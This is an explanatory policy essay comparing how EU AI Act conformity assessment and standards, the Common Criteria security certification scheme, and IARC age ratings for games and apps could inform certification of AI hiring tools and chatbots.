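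Face-identification tools have to go to an outside certifier until the Commission cites the relevant standards, so finishing the standards will reduce outside checking. Legislators did not require outside certification for most listed uses because few certifiers had experience with AI. That was broadly true in 2024, but the exemption means that no independent body has to check a hiring tool before employers use it.

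The Act also imposes duties once the tool is in use. Employers must tell applicants that they are using it, and a rejected applicant can in many cases ask for an explanation of its role in the decision. The provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count as one if it affected compliance and the original assessment didn't cover it, so providers have a reason to describe future updates in advance, perhaps in broad terms.

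Companies that break the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A small vendor with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks a fine of at most €300,000. Losing access to the European market would probably hurt it more.

### What a notified body can miss

Notified bodies have a mixed record in medicine. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body in the PIP breast implant fraud, visited the company eight times between November 1998 and March 2008. It announced every visit, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the evidence, and it never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. Hundreds of thousands of women received the company's implants.

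Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her breast implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. It left compensation to national law. Schmitt lost in Germany, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other victims.

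The EU tightened its supervision of notified bodies in 2013 and passed a new medical-device law in 2017. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. Experts from the Commission and other member states help assess the bodies themselves. Stricter supervision also reduced the number of notified bodies for medical devices from around 80 to around 50 and made manufacturers wait longer for certificates, and in 2023 the EU had to extend its deadlines.

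The AI Act adopts some of this. A notified body can examine training and test data, run its own tests and, if necessary, get access to the model. The 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), add an assessment of the provider's quality management system for AI inside regulated products. They also let certifiers apply once for designation under several laws, which should help with the shortage of certifiers. But the Act requires only periodic audits and doesn't say any must be unannounced.

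A software company could easily commit the equivalent of PIP's fraud by submitting an expensive model for assessment and selling a cheaper one. To catch this, a certifier would have to buy access as an ordinary customer and compare the results.

### Late standards and later deadlines

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the next deadline as August 2025, while slides from the Council of the EU give it as August 2026. Most of the standards have missed both dates.

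In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to speed up the development of standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft which passes its public enquiry can skip the final vote, with comments held over for the next version. This saves time, but a serious flaw in a bias test could go into the first edition even after someone has pointed it out. CEN and CENELEC describe the measure as exceptional and temporary.

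So far they have finished one of the requested standards, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers, so it too is about how a company runs its processes. The Parliament's researchers reported in October that the others, on matters such as risk, data, human oversight and accuracy, were still under development. A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published standards from the committee and 35 in progress, but the published ones include documents other than the requested standards, such as a report on environmental sustainability and a standard for the competence of AI ethicists.

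The European Commission must also cite a published standard before the standard gives a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it reviews a standard after publication and then decides whether to cite it. The Parliament's researchers record the publication of EN 18286 but no citation.

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules when there were still almost no standards to follow. Rules for listed uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old dates. It attributes the delay to late standards and to member states' slowness in setting up authorities and arrangements for conformity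 assessment.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) describes the changes as more cosmetic than real, a way for Brussels to gain time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a delay doesn't fix that. The sixteen extra months are more useful to a vendor that accepts the requirements but can't tell how to meet them. But the new dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, that vendor will be in the same position in December 2027.

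### Why ISO/IEC 42001 wasn't enough

The Commission considered adopting ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, for Article 17, which could have saved time. It ruled the standard unsuitable because the two texts differ in their overall objective and in what they mean by "risk".

ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and it is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a company's hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men but no customer has complained, the company could record a small risk under the ISO definition. Under the Act's definition, the risk includes the harm to the women who were wrongly rejected.

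This reasoning seems right to me as a reading of the Act, but it has a cost for trade.

A company that has already paid for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to do further work to comply with the AI Act. If another country challenged the EU under the WTO rule on international standards, the Commission's finding would presumably be the EU's main defence.

### How much bias is acceptable?

The unfinished standards include those that need the most judgement. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs through the hiring tool, and that 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. The tool accepts 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 10 per cent of unqualified ones, whatever their sex:

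| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and accepted | 48 | 32 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 4 | 6 |
| Total accepted out of 100 | 52 | 38 |

The error rates are identical, so by that measure the tool is fair. But women's acceptance rate is only 73 per cent of men's, and American employment guidelines generally treat anything below 80 per cent as evidence of adverse impact. The vendor could equalise the acceptance rates only by making the error rates unequal. Statistics can't determine which measure should count, particularly if "qualified" reflects the opinions of biased earlier recruiters.

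Human oversight raises a similar problem. If 2,000 people apply and the tool passes the top 400 to a recruiter, nobody sees the other 1,600. Checking each rejection for two minutes would take about 53 hours. A standard could require that, a check of a small sample, or only the recruiter's review of the 400. The choice depends largely on how much employers should spend to protect applicants.

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), warned that the law would leave such choices to standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that large technology companies dominate JTC 21. In 2025 it complained to the Ombudsman and asked for rules on disclosure and balance like those for the Commission's expert groups.

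The Commission replied that the work needs industry's technical knowledge, and that the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude companies that provide AI systems. It also cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Corporate Europe Observatory had done its own count and found that more than half came from companies and consultancies. Both figures could be roughly right if some "independents" are consultants with corporate clients. This is hard to check because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

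Groups outside industry have some influence. Small Business Standards, which the EU helps to fund, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The confederation receives about €366,000 a year in EU operating grants for its standards work on all subjects, which doesn't pay for many experts.

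The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards makes the problem harder because it calls for requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests that are reproducible. JTC 21 can meet these criteria for bias by setting a limit itself, but critics object to it making that value judgement. If it only tells providers to choose a limit and explain it, the standard is less objectionable but much less useful.

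A sensible division would leave the measurements to engineers and the limits to legislators or equality authorities. Even then, setting limits would be difficult in Europe because its discrimination law depends heavily on context, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). A tool could meet a numerical limit, receive the presumption of conformity under the AI Act, and still break discrimination law.

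### Public law in private documents

The Court of Justice has gradually come to treat harmonised standards more like law. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) concerned a youth centre in Dublin whose floors and ceilings cracked because of the crushed rock beneath it. The Court held that the harmonised standard for the rock was part of EU law and that it could therefore interpret the standard, noting that the Commission closely supervises how such standards are made.

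Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal documents, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing copyright. In March 2024 the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. ISO and the IEC, whose texts form part of many European standards, later took the Commission to court over access to standards.

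These rulings would help a rejected applicant read a cited standard on hiring tools, but would help less with finding out who wrote it and why. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. CEN and CENELEC replied that their rules keep working documents within the bodies involved, but that every draft goes through a public enquiry and that they also provide a website and newsletter, which go beyond their usual practice.

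In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the Court had left open whether the public should see minutes and lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). By November she was asking the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), though her recommendations aren't binding.

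The Act also lets the Commission write the rules itself, as "common specifications", if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards, including ones that don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. Following these specifications gives the same presumption of conformity as following harmonised standards, and a provider that doesn't follow them must justify its alternative as equivalent. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans yet to adopt common specifications, but might reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

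Common specifications would let a public body that answers to Parliament and the courts make the value judgements. But the Commission would still need engineers. About a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025, which is enough people to find faults but probably too few to write replacements. Kommerskollegium, Sweden's trade board, adds in *Common Specifications* that the copyright question remains unresolved and that using common specifications before a wider reform could cause fragmentation.

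The Commission proposed that reform in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal aims to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, clarify when common specifications apply and let other standards organisations contribute. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software. Small firms are less satisfied, and SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) calls for them to have stronger representation.

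### Will other countries follow?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way European rules spread to other countries because of the size of the European market. Companies may follow the rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than two, and other governments may then copy the rules.

Data protection is the best example of EU law spreading abroad. Many countries have passed similar laws, partly because the Commission can allow personal data to flow freely to countries with adequate protection. The AI Act offers no comparable reward to a country that copies it. The EU's CE product mark also has some influence abroad. After leaving the EU, Britain planned to replace it with its own mark, but in 2023 it decided to keep accepting the CE mark indefinitely for many goods.

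The three countries where the Canadian company already sells its tool have each drafted AI legislation that covers hiring, with different results. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, includes recruitment in its "high-impact" category, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. In December 2024, Brazil's Senate approved a bill with a high-risk category that covers hiring. Canada's bill, which also covered employment decisions, lapsed in January 2025. The similarity to the EU's categories doesn't prove that the EU influenced these countries, since anyone who lists worrying uses of AI is likely to think of hiring.

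There is much less evidence that countries adopt the European criteria themselves, and most of the standards are unfinished, so there is little to adopt. Companies can also vary software by country more easily than they can vary cars. The Canadian vendor might reuse the European documentation it has already paid for in Seoul, but leave out an expensive check on rejected applicants that Korean law doesn't require.

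Foreign governments also have little say in the criteria. Since a 2022 amendment, only national bodies from the EU and its close partners in the European Economic Area can take the main decisions on standards that the Commission requests. Brazil could copy a European limit on bias, but it would have had no vote on that limit, and if the limit didn't suit Brazilian applicants, Brazil would have to wait for Europeans to change it.

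## Graded certificates recognised across borders: the Common Criteria

Governments from several continents jointly write the Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating the security of products such as passport chips, firewalls and office printers, and accept one another's certificates. It is the longest-running international scheme that grades IT products. Its grades describe how thoroughly evaluators checked a product's security claims, not how secure the product is.

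Governments give the certificates most of their commercial value. American agencies need certified products for national security systems, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former laboratory evaluator's study of how evaluations fail.

### Three sets of criteria become one

By the early 1990s the United States, Canada and a group of European countries each had its own criteria for secure computers, so a company that sold to several governments could face several evaluations. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes the Common Criteria as a unified version of these three sets. ISO and the IEC publish it as ISO/IEC 15408. A companion standard sets out what evaluators have to check, and its fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), came out in May.

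The Common Criteria portal lists 36 members of the recognition arrangement, which do not include China or Brazil. Eighteen members issue certificates, including the United States, Canada, South Korea, India, France and Qatar. The other eighteen, including Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Britain, only accept them.

In countries that issue certificates, a licensed laboratory, chosen and paid by the vendor, evaluates the product. A national certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Most certification bodies are government agencies, and some are close to the intelligence services. The Common Criteria portal's *Members of the CCRA* places Spain's inside the national intelligence centre and lists a Department of Defense address for the American one. In the Netherlands, a private company, TrustCB, runs the scheme.

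Members also check one another's schemes. The operating procedures of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (2004) describe a "shadow certification", in which a team from other members reads a scheme's documents, visits for two weeks and reviews at least two of its evaluations. The team can also interview the people who certified the evaluated products.

Running a scheme takes more staff than some governments want to provide. The Common Criteria portal's *News and Events* records that Singapore left in 2015 because it lacked the resources to run its programme properly. It rejoined the next year as an accepting member and qualified to issue certificates in January 2019. That October, Britain moved from issuing certificates to only accepting them. Its cybersecurity agency said that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant and that few British developers wanted certificates.

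An accepting member avoids this expense. Ethiopia can use a French laboratory's results without having its own laboratory, which is roughly what Mozambique's employment service would need for hiring tools. But Ethiopia gets results only for products that somebody else chose to submit.

### Profiles, targets and levels

A protection profile sets out what a class of products must do. A profile for firewalls might require them to record failed logins and reject unsigned updates. Buyers often write profiles. Japan's Digital Agency wrote one for software used in the country's digital identity system. According to JISEC (2026), the Japanese certification scheme, the agency applied in August 2025 and received a certificate for the profile almost seven months later.

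In a security target, the vendor sets out its claims about what a particular product does and decides which parts of the product the evaluation will cover. Buyers can compare the product with others of its kind if the target follows a profile, but without one the vendor has much more freedom over what to claim.

The evaluation assurance levels run from 1 to 7. Higher levels require more detailed evidence about the design and tests against more capable attackers. A plus sign, as in "4+", means that the vendor has added requirements from beyond the level. Common Criteria portal's *Certified Products List* counts 1,794 current certificates, with figures that run part-way into 2025:

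| Level (including "plus" versions) | Official description | Current certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functionally tested | 21 |
| 2 | Structurally tested | 253 |
| 3 | Methodically tested and checked | 97 |
| 4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | 383 |
| 5 | Semiformally designed and tested | 346 |
| 6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | 168 |
| 7 | Formally verified design and tested | 5 |
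| No numbered level | | 521 |

"Formally verified" means that the developer has mathematically proved properties of the design, but the standard doesn't require a proof that the finished code matches the design.

A product can be certified at a high level for a modest claim. In principle, a vendor could take a hiring tool to level 7 for the claim that it deletes CVs after 30 days, and the certificate would contain no information about how the tool ranks people. An evaluation can also rest on convenient assumptions. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious device to its local network. It also cites Shapiro's analysis of a version of Windows whose level 4 certificate assumed well-managed users with no hostile intentions, conditions that most offices, let alone homes, don't meet.

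### One product from claim to certificate

Panda Security, a company in Bilbao, had one of its security programs certified in Spain. The program records how other applications behave and classifies them using Panda's web services. The Spanish certification body, the Centro Criptológico Nacional, names Panda as manufacturer and sponsor, and Applus Laboratories as evaluator. Panda chose level 2, plus a requirement on how it handles reported flaws, and did not follow a protection profile. The laboratory finished its evaluation in March 2018 and passed the program.

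Patel describes what such a laboratory does. Evaluators install the product by following the vendor's instructions, and sometimes get so lost that they have to reset it and start again. Much of the testing consists of trying things the product should refuse, such as wrong passwords and faulty digital certificates. Evaluators also search public sources for known vulnerabilities and try to exploit what they find, usually assuming an attacker with limited time and standard equipment. The certification body then reviews the evidence.

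This can expose false claims. In one of Patel's examples, a vendor lists twelve encryption options and the evaluator finds nine. Such claims are usually honest mistakes. Someone may have copied them from an older product or a specification sheet.

An evaluation takes from months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Some of that time and money goes to documents that the vendor and laboratory pass back and forth until they contain what the method requires. The boundary of what is being evaluated can also change during the work, and every document that depends on it must then be revised. Patel thinks vendors could avoid much of the delay by running the laboratory's tests themselves first, since many protection profiles come with published tests.

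A buyer of Panda's program would have needed to read the security target to learn how far the evaluation covered the web services. The same question would arise for the Canadian hiring tool, which depends on a rented language model. If the vendor included only its own software in the evaluation and treated the model as part of the environment, the laboratory could pass the tool without examining the model that produces the scores.

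### What members stopped recognising in 2014

Under the older arrangement, members recognised certificates up to level 4, whoever had written the requirements. In September 2014, 26 governments ratified a narrower version. After a three-year transition, they had to recognise only two kinds of certificate:

- those based on a "collaborative" protection profile, which governments, vendors and laboratories from several countries have written together, with checks up to level 4
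- those at level 1 or 2, with or without a shared profile

More than half of the certificates in the table are at level 3 or above. Other members don't have to recognise the extra depth of evaluation unless the certificate follows a collaborative profile. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from the German cybersecurity agency BSI, a note beside the logo on each German certificate shows whether and how the arrangement covers it.

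The governments said they wanted comparable and reproducible results without higher costs or longer delays, and didn't mention any distrust of one another's laboratories. Still, the new limits suggest that states trust a foreign laboratory to follow an agreed procedure more than they trust its judgement. Level 2 evaluations require fairly little judgement, but at level 5 the evaluator has to devise attacks, and a government can't easily tell whether a laboratory abroad has tried hard enough.

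Under the SOG-IS (2010) agreement, a smaller group of European governments recognised one another's certificates above level 4, but only in technical fields such as smart cards, where their laboratories had special experience. Fewer countries were therefore willing to rely on the deeper checks. Similarly, South Korea might well accept a Canadian laboratory's count of the applicants a hiring tool wrongly rejected, but it would probably be slower to accept a Canadian panel's opinion that the tool was fair.

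Members also disagree about whether levels are useful. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) notes that European profiles let vendors choose a level, while American ones don't. None of the 186 current American certificates has a numbered level, whereas 282 of France's 407 are at level 5 or above. The American method makes firewalls easier to compare, and the French one shows how thoroughly evaluators examined a chip. Patel doubts that the two methods will necessarily converge.

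### The European scheme

The European Union now has its own scheme based on the Common Criteria, the EUCC. The regulation, in the version on EUR-Lex (2025), defines the evaluation method by reference to the ISO/IEC standard or the equivalent text that the arrangement's members publish. Canada and South Korea therefore had a part in criteria that European law uses, though they have no part in the EU's AI standards. The EU adds its own rules, and its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes documents meant to make laboratories test the same way.

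sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, an independent database that held 6,995 records in mid-2026, lists French and Dutch certificates with EUCC numbers beside American and Japanese ones. So the European scheme hasn't split off completely. But ICCC's *2026 CC Statistics Report* (2026), a talk at the annual Common Criteria conference, still treated further fragmentation as an open question after the scheme's transition phase. The same conference held a panel on whether problems with mutual recognition were getting any better.

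The system is also small. The Common Criteria portal lists 398 current certificates from 2024. About two-fifths of current certificates are for chips and smart cards. A scheme for AI applications that worked at this pace would cover only a tiny part of the market.

### Certified products with serious flaws

In 2017 researchers revealed a flaw called ROCA in a software library on Infineon's security chips. It let attackers work out some users' private keys from their public ones. Evaluators had certified the chips at high levels, which are meant to indicate resistance to highly capable attackers.

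Estonia used affected chips in its identity cards, which citizens could use to vote online. Janovsky and colleagues report that an Austrian organisation warned all EU members in June 2017. The warning named two affected products and a company that had built on the chips, but not Infineon. Estonia's card used a different chip with the same faulty library, and its government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections.

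Janovsky and colleagues built software that traces which certified products refer to others. It linked 16 certificates directly to the ROCA vulnerability and found another 119 that referred to those. An AI scheme would need similar records from the start, because a fault in one popular language model could affect hundreds of applications.

They also conducted the largest study of certified products and their flaws, using 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates. Their software matched product names and versions to the American government's National Vulnerability Database. When they checked 100 of the matched certificates by hand, 89 per cent of the matches were correct. They found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates and 274 of the archived ones, or about 7 per cent overall. The true share is probably higher, since many flaws are never entered in the database.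 About 41 per cent of the vulnerabilities were public before the certification date.

Higher levels had a limited association with better security. Janovsky and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of products on two measures and runs from −1 to 1. The correlation between a product's level and its number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, which is practically zero. The correlation between level and the average severity of the vulnerabilities was −0.28, so products at higher levels tended to have somewhat less serious flaws. The researchers call the links with severity strong, but "moderate" seems a better word for −0.28.

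The correlation doesn't show that deeper evaluation caused the improvement. Vendors that choose high levels may be more careful, and operating systems differ from printers in ways that affect both their evaluation levels and their flaws. Janovsky and colleagues also left smart cards out of this part of the study because their makers rarely report flaws to the database. Smart cards hold many of the highest-level certificates, so the study provides the least information about those levels.

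Defenders can fairly answer that a Common Criteria certificate was never a guarantee that a product has no flaws. Patel makes this point, but also cites a certified card-payment terminal that researchers defeated with a small hole in the case and a paperclip. Apparently, nobody at the laboratory had thought of such a cheap attack. Ross Anderson and other critics blame the vendor's freedom to choose the laboratory that evaluates its product. Review by a national certification body should make laboratories less lenient, but the public can't check how well this works because much of the evidence is confidential.

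Vendors also rarely seem to lose a certificate over a newly discovered flaw. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, which suggests early withdrawal, and only two of them covered products with a recorded vulnerability.

### When the certified version is the unsafe one

A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. In May 2026, for instance, Japan certified a Fujifilm office printer with version 1.50.5 of its controller software. If Fujifilm fixed a security flaw in version 1.50.6, customers would have to choose between installing an update the certificate doesn't cover and keeping the certified version with a known flaw.

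The arrangement allows "maintenance updates" for minor changes, so that a vendor needn't repeat the whole evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 of these updates for products found to have vulnerabilities after certification. One update came three years after certification and fixed three flaws that were already public. Several others classed the flaws as outside the evaluated part of the product and gave the reasons in a document that isn't public.

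Limiting how long certificates last helps a little. Since June 2019 the Common Criteria portal has archived them after five years, and recent American certificates last two. But two years is still a long time for software that changes every week.

Certifiers are trying faster methods. France and Germany have agreed to recognise each other's fixed-time certificates, according to ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Evaluators have a set amount of time for each of these, which makes the cost and delay predictable but limits how deeply they can look. The ICCC (2026) programme covered Germany's experience with a new method for handling patches and Canada's monitoring of products after certification. Both address a weakness in how certified products are handled after certification, but a cloud service is a harder problem because the vendor can change it for every customer at once.

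### From firewalls to hiring tools

The agreed profile for each use is probably the part of the Common Criteria most worth copying. A profile for hiring tools could specify how a laboratory chooses past job applications to test with, which error rates it measures and how it reports them. Laboratories in Toronto and Seoul could then produce comparable results, even if Canada and South Korea set different pass marks. An AI rating scheme could also borrow the separate grade for how thoroughly a product was checked, as long as buyers didn't mistake it for the tool's score.

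Profiles take time to write and to renew. The members announced their plan for collaborative profiles in September 2012 and published the first ones in February 2015. The database profile dates from June 2020, and the group that wrote it was still discussing an update in autumn 2026. About ten countries and ten to twenty vendors took part in each of the early groups that wrote profiles. That may be enough for firewalls, because the organisation that buys one also suffers if it fails. A group on hiring tools would need people who can speak for applicants.

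Some evaluators are adapting the Common Criteria to AI, mainly to test resistance to attack. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026) describes an ISO/IEC project to grade how capable an attacker must be to mislead a deep-learning system, steal information from it or corrupt its training data. The project's editors come from China, South Korea, Japan and the United States, although China isn't in the recognition arrangement. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) presents a profile for machine-learning systems in general, based on the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity.

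A hiring tool that passed such tests might resist instructions to its language model hidden in an applicant's CV but still reject too many qualified women. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, points out that certification schemes for conventional IT leave out many risks specific to AI.

Patel explains why the method itself fits learned systems badly. A security claim is usually a list, such as the encryption options a firewall supports, and a laboratory can test each item. Nobody can list everything a hiring tool might do with a CV, so a profile would have to rely on measured rates on a sample of applications.

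The version problem is also worse, because new model weights make a new version. Patel considers two solutions, though no scheme has worked out either one yet. One is to certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. This seems unpromising for a hiring tool, because the language model that does the ranking is also the part that changes. The other is to certify the process that produces each version and evaluate a sample of the versions. This looks better, because software can rerun 2,000 old job applications after every update for much less than a security evaluation costs.

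But cheap retesting makes it easier to cheat. A firewall maker can improve its product by studying the published tests and making the firewall refuse every faulty certificate in them. A vendor that knew the 2,000 applications, however, could tune its tool to those cases without improving it on any others. The laboratory would have to keep the applications secret and replace them regularly, which would make it harder for a laboratory in another country to check its results.

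## One questionnaire, different national ratings: age ratings for games and apps

Age ratings for games and apps already combine shared facts about a product with separate national rules for rating it. The International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which four rating authorities launched in 2013, has developers fill in one questionnaire about what their product contains. Software then applies each authority's rules to the same answers, so Brazil and Germany can both use the system without agreeing on what is suitable for a twelve-year-old.

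### From answers to ratings

A developer submitting a game to Google Play answers the questionnaire in the store's submission system. The questions cover violence, bad language, sex, nudity and gambling, and whether users can talk to one another, share their location or buy things. The rating authorities write the questions together, and each programs its own standards into the software. According to IARC's *FAQs*, the questionnaire takes a few minutes for a simple app, and the ratings come back immediately. Nobody at an authority looks at the product before release.

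Nine authorities take part, some of them government bodies and some run by the industry:

| Authority | Main territory |
|---|---|
| Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) | United States and Canada |
| Pan European Game Information (PEGI) | Britain and most of Europe |
| USK | Germany |
| ClassInd | Brazil |
| Australian Classification Board | Australia |
| Game Rating and Administration Committee | South Korea |
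| Digital Game Self-regulation Committee | Taiwan |
| Indonesia Game Rating System | Indonesia |
| Gmedia | Saudi Arabia |

Countries without their own rating authority get a neighbour's rating or a generic one. Google's *Content rating requirements for apps, games, and the ads served on both* places Mexico under the American authority and lists no authority for any African country. A parent in Mozambique therefore sees a rating that reflects no Mozambican standard, a serious gap in a system that is supposed to respect local values.

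Google Play, the Nintendo, Microsoft, PlayStation and Epic stores, Meta's headset store and Fortnite all use the questionnaire. Stores pay IARC a licence fee and developers pay nothing. This avoids the usual problem with raters paid by the companies they rate, because a developer can't shop around for a lenient one. But the stores have an interest in a quick process that doesn't put developers off.

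This work would be hard to do by hand. PEGI used to issue about 1,500 licences a year and now issues about that many a day, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI 25th June 2026* (2026), the minutes of a briefing for European online-safety groups. By its tenth anniversary, IARC had rated more than 16 million games and apps. The Common Criteria, by comparison, produces a few hundred certificates a year.

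### One football game, four ratings

*EA Sports FC 26* is a football game in which users can pay for packs of players without knowing who is in them. Such packs are a kind of "loot box". The game contains very little that would worry a traditional rater, yet its ratings vary widely:

| Authority | Rating | Relevant rule |
|---|---|---|
| ESRB | Everyone | A label mentions random purchases, but they don't raise the age |
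| USK | 12 | Online chat and pressure to spend or keep playing can raise the age |
| Australian Classification Board | M (recommended from 15) | Paid items with an element of chance mean at least M |
| PEGI | 3 at release; the series began moving to 16 in October 2026 | Paid random items mean at least 16 |

TechSpot reports the American, German and original PEGI ratings, and *What is "EA Sports FC"*, from New Zealand's Classification Office, gives the Australian one. New Zealand uses the Australian rating but treats it as advice. EA also sells the game on disc, which usually requires a separate certificate, so the authorities didn't rely on the questionnaire alone for this game. PEGI is applying the same new criteria to the questionnaire and to disc certificates.

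Australia shows most clearly that the rule causes the difference in ratings. The Australian Classification Board rated *EA SPORTS FC™ 24* G, for general audiences, and a year later rated *EA SPORTS FC™ 25* M. Both entries mention chance-based purchases. Between the two ratings, in September 2024, Australia introduced its minimum rating for games with such purchases.

PEGI's new rule is based on a judgement about how cautious to be. Better Internet for Kids reports that academics told PEGI there was no hard evidence that loot boxes cause harm or lead to gambling, but PEGI still chose an age rating of 16. A developer can truthfully answer a questionnaire about whether a game sells random packs, but the answer can't determine how much that should worry a parent.

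Separate ratings can also become more alike without a treaty. PEGI took the idea for its updated criteria from Germany, where similar criteria have raised the ratings of about one in three affected games since 2023, according to Lewis Silkin's *PEGI announces major update to age rating criteria* (2026). German raters also give credit for safer design, so a game with spending switched off by default can get a lower age rating. Only one game used this option in two years, which suggests that most publishers prefer the sales to a lower rating.

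### Keeping developers honest

Google requires the questionnaire for every new app, and again whenever an update would change an answer. It can remove an app if the developer misrepresents its content. The authorities monitor ratings after release and can override them, and IARC sends the corrections to the stores. If an authority refuses to classify an app, Google removes it only in that authority's territory.

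Losing Google Play would probably be worse for a small developer than a fine, and it doesn't require a government to take anyone to court. Some governments also enforce the ratings by law, as in Britain, where shops can't legally sell a PEGI 16 game to a younger child (VGC, *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16*, 2026). Google also stops users it has identified as minors from getting 18+ apps in the European Economic Area, Brazil and a few other countries.

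This works only where a store cooperates. Apple has its own rating system, and the PC games store Steam lets publishers decide whether to show a PEGI rating. PEGI complained at the June briefing that developers were moving to Steam because it has fewer rules.

Self-declaration also produces mistakes. In *Beneath the Label* (2023), Leon Xiao, who researches loot-box regulation, reported that 71 of 100 popular Google Play games known to contain loot boxes lacked the required warning. This is a poor result, because any developer knows whether a game has loot boxes and any player can check. But it concerns only one label, so it isn't an error rate for ratings in general.

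In a July letter to Google, the American senator Ossoff (2026) cited a campaign group's finding that 90 per cent of apps in Google's store have the lowest rating, 3+. A high share is to be expected, because many apps are calculators, torches and bus timetables. Parents would learn more from the answers to Ossoff's questions about how many people at Google work on ratings and how many complaints they receive.

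Parents seem to know the labels. In a survey that PEGI (2026) presented, 79 per cent of 5,114 parents of children who play games recognised the icons. Half of those who recognised them said they had used the ratings and always followed them, although they may have been exaggerating.

### Chatbots in the existing schemes

Age ratings now partly cover AI chatbots. A chatbot on Google Play needs a content rating like any other app, but South Korea's and Australia's authorities rate only games on the store, so chatbots in those countries get other ratings. The new PEGI criteria cover purchases, random items, pressure to return and unrestricted communication, but have no separate category for AI. Apple told developers to count "AI assistants and chatbot functionality" when they report how often sensitive content appears, according to 9to5Mac.

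Brazil has gone further. Correio Braziliense (2025) reported that its justice ministry added "interactivity" to its rating criteria in October 2025, and that the minister, Ricardo Lewandowski, mentioned dangerous interactions with AI agents. The rules for apps took effect in March 2026. Developers still rate their own apps at first, but the ministry assesses AI systems within apps individually and can change a rating, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*. The ministry has already used the wider criteria on social networks, raising TikTok's rating from 14 to 16 and WhatsApp's from 12 to 14, according to gov.br's *Oito redes redefiniram idades* (2026).

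Some governments regulate chatbots without rating them. Australia has enforceable codes with penalties of up to A$49.5 million, according to *AI chatbots and companions*, from the Canadian children's hospital SickKids. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) states that American state legislatures considered about 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and that 16 became law. These laws can apply to chatbots that people use through a website, where no app store can require a questionnaire.

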